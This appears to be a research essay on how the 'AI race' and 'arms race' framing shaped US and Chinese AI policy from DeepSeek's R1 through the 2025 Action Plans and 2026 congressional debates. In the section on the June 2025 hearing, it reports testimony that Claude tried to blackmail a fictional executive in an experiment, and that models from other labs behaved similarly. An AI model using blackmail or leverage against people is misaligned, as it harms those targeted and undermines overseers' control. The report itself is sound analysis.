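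The public record fits Transformer's dates better. Sullivan did not mention AGI in September 2022, and the Commerce Department justified its rules by citing nuclear weapons, missiles and surveillance. But officials can have reasons they do not publish, and The Cairo Review's account is partly about private influence. Both accounts could be right if a few advisers were thinking about AGI in 2022 and their superiors started to do so after seeing ChatGPT.

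*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the controls and ChatGPT as separate blows to China that came almost together, during a severe economic slowdown. ChatGPT showed Chinese leaders that their companies had fallen behind, and the controls threatened to keep them behind. The controls turned out to matter less than many feared in late 2022, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

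The Chinese government responded by regulating AI companies less strictly. In April 2023, regulators proposed requiring all chatbot output to be true and accurate, which was practically impossible. After scholars and companies objected, the regulators published a much softer version in July. Singer and Sheehan attribute this change to the need to catch up and to revive the economy, and either ChatGPT or the export controls could have created that need. The cause of China's complaints about containment is easier to narrow down, because ChatGPT gave China no reason to make them. They could come from the October controls, but also from US restrictions placed on Huawei years earlier.

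## What changed after DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025

The Biden administration had used export controls to keep American AI as far ahead of Chinese AI as possible. Then DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, which matched recent OpenAI models, reportedly for a fraction of the cost. Eight days later, the leader of the Senate Democrats warned of what would happen if China "beats the U.S." to AGI.

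### The first fortnight

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Machine-learning specialists noticed immediately, but *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) puts the peak of public attention a week later.

On Sunday, 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that "DeepSeek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment", according to NTD's *Trump Says China’s DeepSeek a ‘Wake-Up Call’ for US Tech Companies*. By Monday, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American App Store. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value that day.

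The fall in Nvidia's shares is weak evidence that investors thought China was winning. DeepSeek said it had spent about $6 million on training, while some American models had cost more than $100 million. If training could be that cheap, companies everywhere might buy fewer chips. A Chinese company that had caught up by buying huge numbers of Nvidia's chips would presumably have pushed the share price up.

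President Trump responded the same day, Steidler reports in *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*, calling DeepSeek's achievement a "positive" and a "wakeup call" for American industries, which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He thought American companies could use the same methods, spend less and "get the same result", and promised that they would "dominate the future like never before". These remarks use the race frame in its broad sense, without mentioning weapons or Sputnik.

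Also on 27 January, Chuck Schumer told the Senate that the news "has been called AI's 'Sputnik moment' for America" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He was repeating other people's phrase, but then warned that without leadership from Congress "we are going to fall behind".

The next day, in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he again attributed the Sputnik comparison to others, but went further by saying that DeepSeek's work was "nothing compared to what will happen if China beats the U.S." to AGI. He wanted Congress to pass legislation and make "the investments necessary for the U.S. to win". He offered no evidence that R1 had brought China close to AGI. He also spoke as though DeepSeek had announced R1 on 27 January and reached the top of the App Store "within hours", which made the event seem more sudden than it was.

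### Arguments over the Sputnik comparison

Commentators took all three stances towards Andreessen's phrase "Sputnik moment". *DeepSeek*, an editorial in The New York Sun, asserted it in the subtitle, "The New Sputnik Moment". *No, DeepSeek isn’t America’s AI Sputnik moment*, an opinion piece in The Hill, rejected it. At the end of the week, Fox News Radio's *A “Sputnik Moment” That Hastened The AI Arms Race* asserted in its headline that R1 had sped up an arms race, but its text said only that entrepreneurs and policymakers worried about a Sputnik moment.

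R1 came from a private company that let anyone download the model, whereas Sputnik was a Soviet state project and Americans could not launch copies of it. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told the House science committee that comparing R1 to Sputnik was "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". He still saw a challenge, because China was now distributing models close to the best available "globally, fast, and for free".

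European commentators focused on other aspects of the same news. In *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French think tank IFRI, Pajot (2025) described R1 as a significant improvement on existing technology rather than a revolution. He doubted some of DeepSeek's figures and thought Europe could find its own way in a competition that was "far from being a zero-sum game". In *Will China’s DeepSeek liberate AI from US tech giants?*, Stokel-Walker (2025) considered whether cheap models could make AI affordable for public services.

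The Columbia Journalism Review judged that much of the media coverage had treated DeepSeek as a geopolitical story. That is plausible, but it is an impression. A brief search found no count of language describing AI as a race before and after R1 in news, Congress or the People's Daily.

Several studies of the period measured things other than the arms race frame. The Bluesky researchers measured attention in posts from 1 January to 1 March 2025 and found a sharp, almost simultaneous spike in AI and academic communities. *Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek* (2026) examined topics and feelings on Reddit, where users discussed DeepSeek as both a technical tool and a geopolitical issue. Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, analysed emotions and AI ethics in 20,037 posts on the Chinese platform Weibo. The posts end in January 2025, so they cover at most eleven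 days after R1's release.

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition*, the closest thing to a count of official language, used a large language model to trace how the two governments described each other. American statements became persistently hostile in March 2018 and Chinese ones in May 2019. The study covers the whole relationship rather than AI specifically. But both governments were already describing each other as adversaries more than five years before R1, so hostile reactions to it do not necessarily show that it changed anyone's mind.

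### Four readings of one chip

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) summarise the most direct comparison of how Americans and Chinese talked about DeepSeek. Their study, "AI is Discursive, AI is Material", compares material from the months after R1's release: American government texts, the website of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They organise the comparison around sovereignty, scale and openness.

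For sovereignty, they look at what each group said about the Nvidia H800, the chip DeepSeek trained its model on. Nvidia had reduced the chip's specifications so that the export controls would allow its sale in China.

| Country | Official reading | Public reading |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | Nvidia's share price |
| China | A blockade that failed | Still dependent on Nvidia's software |

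American officials took DeepSeek's success as evidence that the chip export controls had gaps. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhua, by contrast, described the restrictions on 26 March as an attempt to "strangle" (扼杀) Chinese industry, and said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that they could hold back Chinese AI.

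Both official readings are hard to disprove. If DeepSeek had failed, American officials could have said that the controls were working. Since it succeeded, they could say that the controls should be stricter. Xinhua could treat any Chinese success as a defeat for the blockade. DeepSeek's use of the H800 is weak evidence for either reading. Nvidia built the chip for legal sale in China, so its presence there does not show that banned chips were leaking. Training a model on it also does not show that DeepSeek can do without Nvidia chips.

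Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but similarly noted that it still relied on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips. On Reddit, these chips came up mostly in connection with Nvidia's share price.

Liu and Widder find circular reasoning in the belief that better AI always needs more computing power. R1 seemed to weaken that belief because it needed so little, but American officials argued that efficient Chinese models strengthened the case for more energy and faster building. Liu and Widder use the term "discursive-material articulation" for a cycle in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, and people then cite the results as proof of the race.

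The table labels each collection by its dominant reading, so the comparison cannot show how common any reading was. A reading could dominate with 90 percent of the texts, or with 30 percent if the rest were split among many other readings. Because all the texts are about reactions to DeepSeek, they also cannot show whether people used the race frame more after R1 than before.

Liu and Widder conclude that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes", and that technology enthusiasts in both countries know this. The interpretations of the chip do not support the claim about what enthusiasts know. Someone who watches Nvidia's share price may firmly believe in a race with China. An engineer who says China still depends on CUDA doubts that China has won, but may still believe there is a race.

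### Whether Chinese state media spoke of winning

On 14 February, Xinhua described R1 as 横空出世, which Liu and Widder translate as an "arrival out of nowhere". In their account, the article said that R1 had put China in the lead and left the United States following. That is close to a claim of victory and differs markedly from the 2017 plan, in which the State Council admitted a "relatively large" gap in core algorithms and chips.

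Commentators at the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, were more reserved. For *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (2025), the Italian scholar Emma Lupano collected all 27 commentaries that mentioned DeepSeek on the newspaper's Chinese website over about two months, which totaled roughly 65,000 characters. Lupano used software to find terms that were unusually frequent compared with ordinary Chinese web pages, then read the texts closely.

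The distinctive terms fell into three groups: private companies and "Chinese-style modernisation", China as a "strong country" (强国), and China as a generous partner. None is about a race. But the software might not pick out a common word such as 竞争 ("competition"). Its comparison texts also date from 2017, so newer Party slogans were bound to stand out.

The first commentary appeared on 6 February, seventeen days after R1. The Spring Festival holiday probably accounts for some of the delay. No later article discussed DeepSeek's technology at length or quoted prominent people in China and abroad to support a triumphal tone. Many of the later ones were about private business, because on 17 February Xi Jinping met the heads of large technology companies, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Their writers usually presented DeepSeek as one of the "six little dragons of Hangzhou", a group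 of successful young companies, and gave the credit to the Chinese people and the Party.

On 26 February, a commentator wrote that China was not trying "to compete for the so-called 'global scientific and technological dominance'". The Chinese term for dominance, 主导地位, is close to the one the State Council had used in 2017 for what developed countries wanted. Commentary that day called China a "major country" (大国) in science and technology, on its way to becoming a "strong country". Lupano suggests that describing full strength as still to come helps to justify the Party's continued rule. The description may also have been accurate, given what the engineers on Zhihu were saying about CUDA.

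The commentators were not always so modest. On 18 February one wrote that Chinese companies could "lead the world" (为天下先) in the most advanced fields, and that the little dragons had shown China could break through "high walls", an allusion to America's "small yard, high fence" policy. Describing R1 as a victory over American restrictions lets a writer celebrate it without admitting that China is in a race. As Singer and Sheehan argue, China's AI policy has changed with how strong the country believes itself to be, so even this limited confidence could have affected policy.

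Lupano also read 15 articles from the newspaper's Italian edition and found them more assertive. They reported that DeepSeek had alarmed the American technology industry and shaken its "invincibility". This reverses the pattern in Xi's 2021 speech to scientists, which was milder in the official English translation than in Chinese.

The contrast may reflect the type of article as much as the audience. The Chinese collection contains only commentaries, while the Italian one includes news reports, and a report on the fall in American shares naturally sounds more dramatic than an essay on private enterprise. The Italian edition is also small, with only two journalists who regularly sign articles.

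Chinese writers outside the main state media were more willing to describe a contest. Wang Xingfu (2025), a philosopher and professor at Fudan University, wrote in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* that DeepSeek's entry into a field dominated by the United States had "set off global competition" (引发了全球竞争) and made AI a key geopolitical bargaining chip. Wang thus traced the competition to a Chinese company, while official accounts usually blamed American restrictions for the tension.

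An editorial in the Beijing Cultural Review, available in English in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, contrasted America's "runaway tech capital" with DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach. Like Representative Krishnamoorthi's 2023 remark about "two distinct systems", it presented AI as a contest between ways of organising society.

### The Select Committee's report on DeepSeek

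On 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which had spoken of "must-win technologies" in 2023, published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an investigation of the company. The report's executive summary calls DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and accuses it of sending users' data to China, censoring answers as Chinese law requires, and building its model with stolen American technology.

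This is mostly the language of crime and espionage. The clearest use of the race frame is a quotation at the top from an unnamed American AI executive, who says the United States leads by something "closer to three months", not the 18 months some claim. The summary gives no calculation to support the figure. *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, HSToday's news item on the findings, presents the estimate as the committee's own "key assessment".

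The committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Together with the accusations about chips, this claim explained how a Chinese company could have caught up despite American superiority. The explanation matters for policy because better protection might restore the lead if DeepSeek succeeded by taking American technology, but tighter controls would do less if its engineers had mainly found more efficient methods, as Pajot's reading suggests. Both could be true, since a company can copy a rival's answers and also improve the methods.

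According to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*, the committee recommended widening export controls, enforcing them better, and preparing for "strategic surprise related to advanced AI". In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee also demanded answers from Nvidia about the chips. The report was bipartisan, as the 2023 hearing had been.

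### Two races at the June hearing

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. In his opening remarks, the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and said, "We are in a new Cold War". In 2023 his predecessor, Mike Gallagher, had cited the Cold War as a historical example. Moolenaar's claim that a new one had begun is much closer to the arms race frame. Two chairmen's opening remarks are not enough to show that the whole committee had changed its language.

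Moolenaar called DeepSeek "a weapon for authoritarian control" and used it to argue for the Chip Security Act, which would require makers of advanced chips to verify their chips' locations. Raja Krishnamoorthi, still the senior Democrat, announced a bill to stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian models. He said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", but gave no evidence in his opening statement.

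He also showed a clip from *The Matrix* and said nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe". He ended by defending immigration and research grants as "how America wins". Within a few minutes, he had used the contest to argue for restricting a rival's products, regulating American ones, admitting foreign researchers and spending more on science.

The three witnesses disagreed about what kind of contest it was. Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, preferred "competition" to "race". He said that the contest's boundaries were poorly defined and nobody could predict how it would develop, so America had to think about keeping its advantage over the long term and could not win "merely by playing defense".

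Mark Beall, who had helped start the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that there were two races. The first was for "commercial dominance", a label he also applied to military and geopolitical advantage. The second was towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He called this one "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such systems whichever country built them.

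In his written statement, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Beall said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States and China might need a treaty. He left out both points when he spoke. He said that the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, and quickly added that he was not suggesting Facebook friend requests.

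Beall's distinction usefully separates a contest that a country could win from one that might have no winner, but it is hard to apply to policy. The same companies would use the same chips and many of the same methods in both races, so a treaty that slowed work on superintelligence would probably slow some commercial work too. Beall wanted deregulation and "acceleration" in the first race and restraint in the second, but he did not explain in his opening statement where the first ended and the second began.

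Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a single race. He said that "America can win the race to build powerful AI" but that it also had to "get safety right". By powerful AI he meant something like "a country of geniuses in a data center", which he thought companies might be able to build by late 2026 or early 2027. Beall argued, at least in writing, that the danger of superintelligence meant nobody could win, but Clark saw the danger as a further reason for America to win, because "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China".

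Clark's evidence for that was mixed. He said that DeepSeek's models carried the same risks as American ones but lacked the protections that Anthropic and others added. Krishnamoorthi gave an example in which DeepSeek wrote a blog post promoting anorexia and Anthropic's model Claude refused. But Clark also told the committee that Claude had tried to blackmail a fictional executive in an experiment, and that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly when tested. This suggests that American companies had not solved how to control their models either. Clark asked for stronger chip controls, which would hold back his company's competitors.

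While Congress was debating a moratorium on state AI laws, Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, asked whether America could win if each state regulated AI separately. Mahnken wanted more details. Beall said that thousands of state bills would slow the country down in "the race with China", but that the public wanted protection, so the best answer was federal rules that replaced the state ones. He added that the two countries' relative speed was what mattered, and that the United States could move faster and "also slow China down", much as Jake Sullivan had argued in 2022.

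## How winning the race became stated American policy, July 2025 to April 2026

The witnesses at the June 2025 hearing disagreed about whether America was in one race, two races or a competition with no clear end. Four weeks later, on 23 July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), written by the president's advisers. It begins: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." Its full title starts with "Winning the Race". In 2019 Defense Secretary Esper had talked of a race on stage, but the Pentagon had left the word out of its written AI strategy.

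### A contest for customers

The White House invoked the race mainly in the two-page introduction, as the reason for the instructions to federal agencies that follow. The word "race" appears six times there, including one reference to the space race. In the 21 pages of recommendations, it appears once as a noun, in a passage about the electricity grid, and once as a verb, in a complaint that other countries "have raced ahead of us" in collecting scientific data. The phrase "arms race" does not appear in the document.

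Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. A White House press release (2025) quoted Rubio as saying "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable". The launch took place at a Washington summit also called "Winning the AI Race", according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Its hosts were the All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology executives together with members of Congress.

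According to the introduction, the side with "the largest AI ecosystem" will write the world's AI standards and gain both economically and militarily. The White House did not define "ecosystem", but the chapter on diplomacy makes the meaning fairly clear. It calls for America to sell its chips, models and software to every country willing to join its alliance, because failing to meet the demand would be "an unforced error" that sent those countries to its rivals. Sacks, quoted in Transformer, said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

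The contest in the Action Plan is very different from the one the USCC had wanted eight months earlier, when it asked Congress to fund a Manhattan Project for AGI. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

A contest for customers can go on indefinitely, unlike a race to build a particular machine, which ends when somebody builds it. The introduction reflects this, perhaps by accident, when it describes a race "to achieve" dominance and, three sentences later, the need to "retain" it. The space race is therefore an odd comparison, since everyone could see when someone had reached the moon.

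The White House also wanted the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" and wanted to deny advanced chips to "foreign adversaries". But unlike Esper in 2019 and the Commerce Department in 2022, it did not describe a Chinese military build-up that America had to answer. The plan uses the race frame in its broad sense, but not the arms race frame.

The action plan's introduction does not mention China. The recommendations name China or its institutions five times: twice in a proposal to test Chinese models for propaganda, twice in a passage on international bodies, and once in a comparison of electricity grids. Elsewhere the White House wrote of "adversaries", "competitors" or "rivals". In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Ford (2025) summarised the policy for Lawfare as being about supremacy "in the race with China". The White House surely meant China, but Ford added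 the name. In this one respect the American introduction resembles China's 2017 plan, which mentioned only "developed countries".

The White House used the race mainly to argue for removing rules. It wrote that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", told agencies to limit AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective, and asked for faster environmental permits for data centers. Yet many of the plan's more than 90 recommendations would make as much sense without a race, including guidance on fake evidence in court and a study of sequencing the genomes of living things on federal land. Several concern safety, such as research into how AI models work internally, tests for whether they could help someone make biological weapons, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, but none proposes working with China on these dangers.

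### Two Chinese plans that name no rival

Three days after the American launch, Premier Li Qiang announced a Chinese plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). The official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), describes AI as "an international public good" that needs "global solidarity". It treats the United Nations as "the main channel" for international rules and calls for leading AI countries to build infrastructure and laboratories with developing ones. It does not use the words "race", "competition" or "rival".

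Even China's usual complaints are milder in its 2025 plan. Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance objected to trade barriers and called for military restraint. The 2025 plan does not mention military AI, and its only trace of the earlier complaints is a request to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The Chinese government may have softened its language because it was inviting other countries to join projects, and a list of grievances against Washington would have made the invitation less attractive.

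In August, China's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) set out "AI Plus", a domestic program to spread AI through the whole economy. More than 70 percent of the target market should be using new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The State Council wanted AI to help with crop breeding, housework, medical diagnosis and care for the elderly. In 2017 it had presented AI as "a new focus of international competition" and set a date for occupying the commanding heights. Neither idea appears in the AI Plus document, though it calls for breakthroughs in AI chips. Its closest reference to a contest is a promise to "take the lead" by 2027 in combining AI with six fields, which could mean leading other countries or only the rest of the Chinese economy.

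| | America's AI Action Plan | Global AI Governance Action Plan | AI Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 23 July 2025 | 26 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Main audience | American agencies and companies | Foreign governments | Chinese ministries and provinces |
| Rivals | "Adversaries" and "rivals"; China in five places | None | None |
| Cooperation | With allies, and against Chinese influence | With all countries, through the UN | With all countries, through the UN |
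| AGI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Sign of success | The largest AI ecosystem | Wider access to AI, especially in poorer countries | Over 90 percent adoption by 2030 |

The American plan is best compared with AI Plus, since both are programs for a government's own officials. Many commentators instead compare it with China's July plan, which exaggerates the contrast because that plan is an appeal to foreigners. The American plan and AI Plus still differ in their stated aims. The White House cited rivalry as the reason for its program, while the State Council cited economic growth and better living standards.

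Chinese officials and scholars still described a contest on other occasions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the computer scientist Gao Wen as writing in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Gao had lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018. In April 2025, at the Politburo's second study session on AI, Xi told officials to master core technologies such as high-end chips.

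In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from September 2025, Di, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, compared Americans waiting for superintelligence to Daoists seeking immortality, and Chinese companies to skilled craftsmen. He wanted China to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get developing countries to adopt Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary", and compared this to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". Di wrote for a university journal, so the essay is not official policy, but its idea of winning is almost the same as the White House's. In both, the winner is the country whose technology everyone else uses.

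Davutoğlu argues in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* that the July plans also share an aim, since each government wants the world to adopt its own way of governing AI. This is plausible, but Davutoğlu's further claim that the timing was "no coincidence" is harder to accept, because Trump had ordered the American plan in January and China released its own at an annual conference, whose organisers must have chosen the date well in advance.

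The American plan's first sentence reached people at that conference. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai had complained that the sentence made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for AI safeguards. This is one person's remark, reported secondhand, but it is rare direct evidence of how a Chinese listener heard American race language.

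### Coal, permits and chips in Congress

At a House Ways and Means subcommittee hearing in January 2026, Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained about how often people said that America had to win the AI race with China. He called the phrase "commonplace", worried that politicians "just keep saying it", and asked what strategies they had. He objected that the phrase had become a substitute for a plan, though he did not deny that there was a race.

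The remark comes from Roll Call's April 2026 survey of congressional hearings, which found both parties fond of the phrase. The survey selects quotations and doesn't count them, so it can show the range of purposes the phrase served but not which was most common. It also shows members freely using the term "arms race", which the national security commission had kept out of its executive summary in 2021.

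Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in January that the country "is in an AI arms race with China". He was speaking about a bill that would let the president waive certain environmental rules for refineries that process critical minerals, which go into the chips that run AI. At an earlier hearing on broadband permits, Guthrie had compared how quickly the two countries build high-speed railways, but added that he did not want America to "just do what China does".

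At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Arms Race Against ...", Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, said the United States was "on the precipice of losing the AI race" because China was building new coal-fired power stations. He wanted data centers to use more American coal. Jake Ellzey, a Texas Republican, said investment in "advanced energy solutions" for data centers would keep the country competitive in the race.

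The worry about electricity has some basis. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Tarun Chhabra of the AI company Anthropic said that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. But the report Chhabra cited for the figure was about record growth in solar and wind power, which gives little support to Barr's argument about coal.

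Democrats used the same premise against the Trump administration. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said there was "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race" and that he was therefore "alarmed" that the administration was letting companies sell some AI chips to China. He accused the administration of using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations" and promoted his own bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips.

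The disagreement over chips followed party lines less closely than the one over coal and permits. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, backed a bill requiring certain chips to have a way of verifying their location, and said it was about "winning the AI arms race". He called it "nonsensical" to give China "any advantage in this whatsoever". On this issue Mast was closer to Meeks than to the White House, which allowed the sales, although the Action Plan had also suggested exploring location checks.

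Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people "used" it "to unlock" other policies, such as overriding state laws, building infrastructure faster and controlling exports. He said Congress should judge those policies on their merits. Guthrie's bill is a good example. If the environmental rules for refineries are badly designed, Congress could change them without mentioning China, and if they prevent serious pollution, a race with China does not make the pollution less harmful.

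It is doubtful that any of this persuaded voters. In a RAND survey from spring 2025, 37 percent of respondents called American leadership in AI "critical". In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, 80 percent said they were concerned about AI. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, thought the race with China might make data centers "more palatable", particularly to Republicans. But he noted that politicians had also asked voters to accept higher energy prices for national security during the war with Iran, and that voters "by and large aren't buying that".

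### What companies asked for

In March 2026 the Hill and Valley Forum, which had co-hosted the Action Plan's launch, held a conference in the same Washington hall. Munis (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* that China came up in nearly every session. Senator Rick Scott said that the Chinese government "wants to destroy our way of life". The investor Keith Rabois spoke of "an existential AI race" and said his firm would not invest in China. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense contractor Palantir, called AI "an American birthright" but thought that American laboratories were too obsessed with AGI.

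Politicians and executives agreed more about the race than about what companies should give up to win it. House Speaker Mike Johnson asked the audience to "keep American technology American" and to accept "some minor constraints, relative to competitors in foreign countries". Senator Jim Banks promoted a bill that would make chip companies offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them. These lawmakers cited the race as a reason for companies to accept limits, while the companies usually cited it as a reason to oppose them.

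The fullest account of the companies' side is "When the Chips Are Down", a 2026 paper by Yi-Ling Liu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on the paper, contains plenty of evidence that companies used the frame. Such evidence is fairly easy to find because companies publish their advertisements, letters and testimony. Evidence that the frame changed a decision is much rarer, because it requires some sign that officials would have chosen differently without it.

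Scale AI prepares data for training AI models and sells to the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code at the bottom led to a letter with a five-point plan. Kratsios, one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan, had been a managing director at Scale.

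The connection shows that Scale's ideas could easily have reached the White House, but not that they changed anything there. Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the day before the advertisement appeared, and Scale's $249 million Pentagon contract dated from 2022.

The link with military spending in general is also suggestive but weak. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argued that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both men's companies won large contracts. Transformer presents these facts together, but the Pentagon had been describing Chinese military AI as a threat since at least 2019 and could have asked for more money without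 encouragement from its suppliers.

In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had already written that the greatest risk of AI was China winning "global dominance". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting in his veto message that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. He may have had other, unpublished reasons, but the record does not show that fear of China decided the veto.

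Readers can compare what OpenAI requested in its March 2025 comments on the Action Plan with what the White House later wrote. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal. It warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government, and loosen copyright limits on training data. It also complained about the growing "patchwork" of state AI laws. Google described a "global AI competition" too, and asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

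The White House called for faster construction of data centers and more AI in government. It did not address copyright. It offered much less on state laws than Google wanted, saying it would limit some funding to states with burdensome rules but that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". Companies therefore did not get everything they had used the race to argue for. Even where the policy matched their requests, it is hard to tell whether the requests influenced it, because Trump's January order had called for removing barriers to American AI two months before OpenAI made its requests.

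Companies also spent money on elections and public opinion. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. Its chief executive argued that state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own. This spending came too late to influence the Action Plan, but it shows that the companies thought the argument was worth funding.

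Technology companies disagreed about chip exports, and each side said its policy would win the race. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks similarly thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to develop its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted tighter controls. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined them.

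The disagreement over chip sales depends partly on how the speaker defines winning. If the first country to build AGI wins, selling chips to a rival looks reckless, but if the country with the most customers wins, refusing to sell looks like giving up part of the market.

The best evidence that the race influenced decisions comes from the previous administration. In January 2025 Axios reported that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials "came back to China", and that the officials had intended every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. Unlike a company's advertisement, this shows what officials believed, but it does not show that companies had persuaded them. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, R. David Edelman denies that competition is "the motivating element driving the majority of U.S. policy", and says people focus on it because it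 is simple. Both accounts could be right, since the race with China could explain the chip controls without explaining most U.S. policy.

Transformer's funding deserves as much attention as that of the companies it covers. Liu discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and RAND, two organizations that Liu names as influences on Biden's policy. Hashim, one of the paper's co-authors, edits Transformer. These ties do not make the quotations less accurate, but the article has more on who benefits from the frame than on whether the officials who used it were wrong.

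### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, objects to one use of the arms race frame, the "Regulation Sacrifice." This is Abiri's term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race and can fix the resulting problems later. Without settling whether there is a race, Abiri argues that giving up the rules would make a country safer only if three assumptions were true, and that all three are false.

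The first assumption is that a lead won by speed will last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary advantage. A company could use the same figures to argue against even a short delay. But the figures make it hard to promise that America can win first and regulate later, because its lead may never be secure enough for it to stop racing.

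The second is that rules slow companies down. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty about who is liable when something goes wrong, and compares them with environmental standards for cars. This is the weakest of the three replies because, as Abiri notes, much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns the environment. Those findings may not help much in predicting whether safety tests would delay a new AI model.

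The third assumption is that the country with fewer rules and faster progress will be more secure. Abiri instead expects weaker rules to leave it more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to biological weapons in a few years, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control. This objection is the hardest to answer by appealing to the race, because a terrorist can misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

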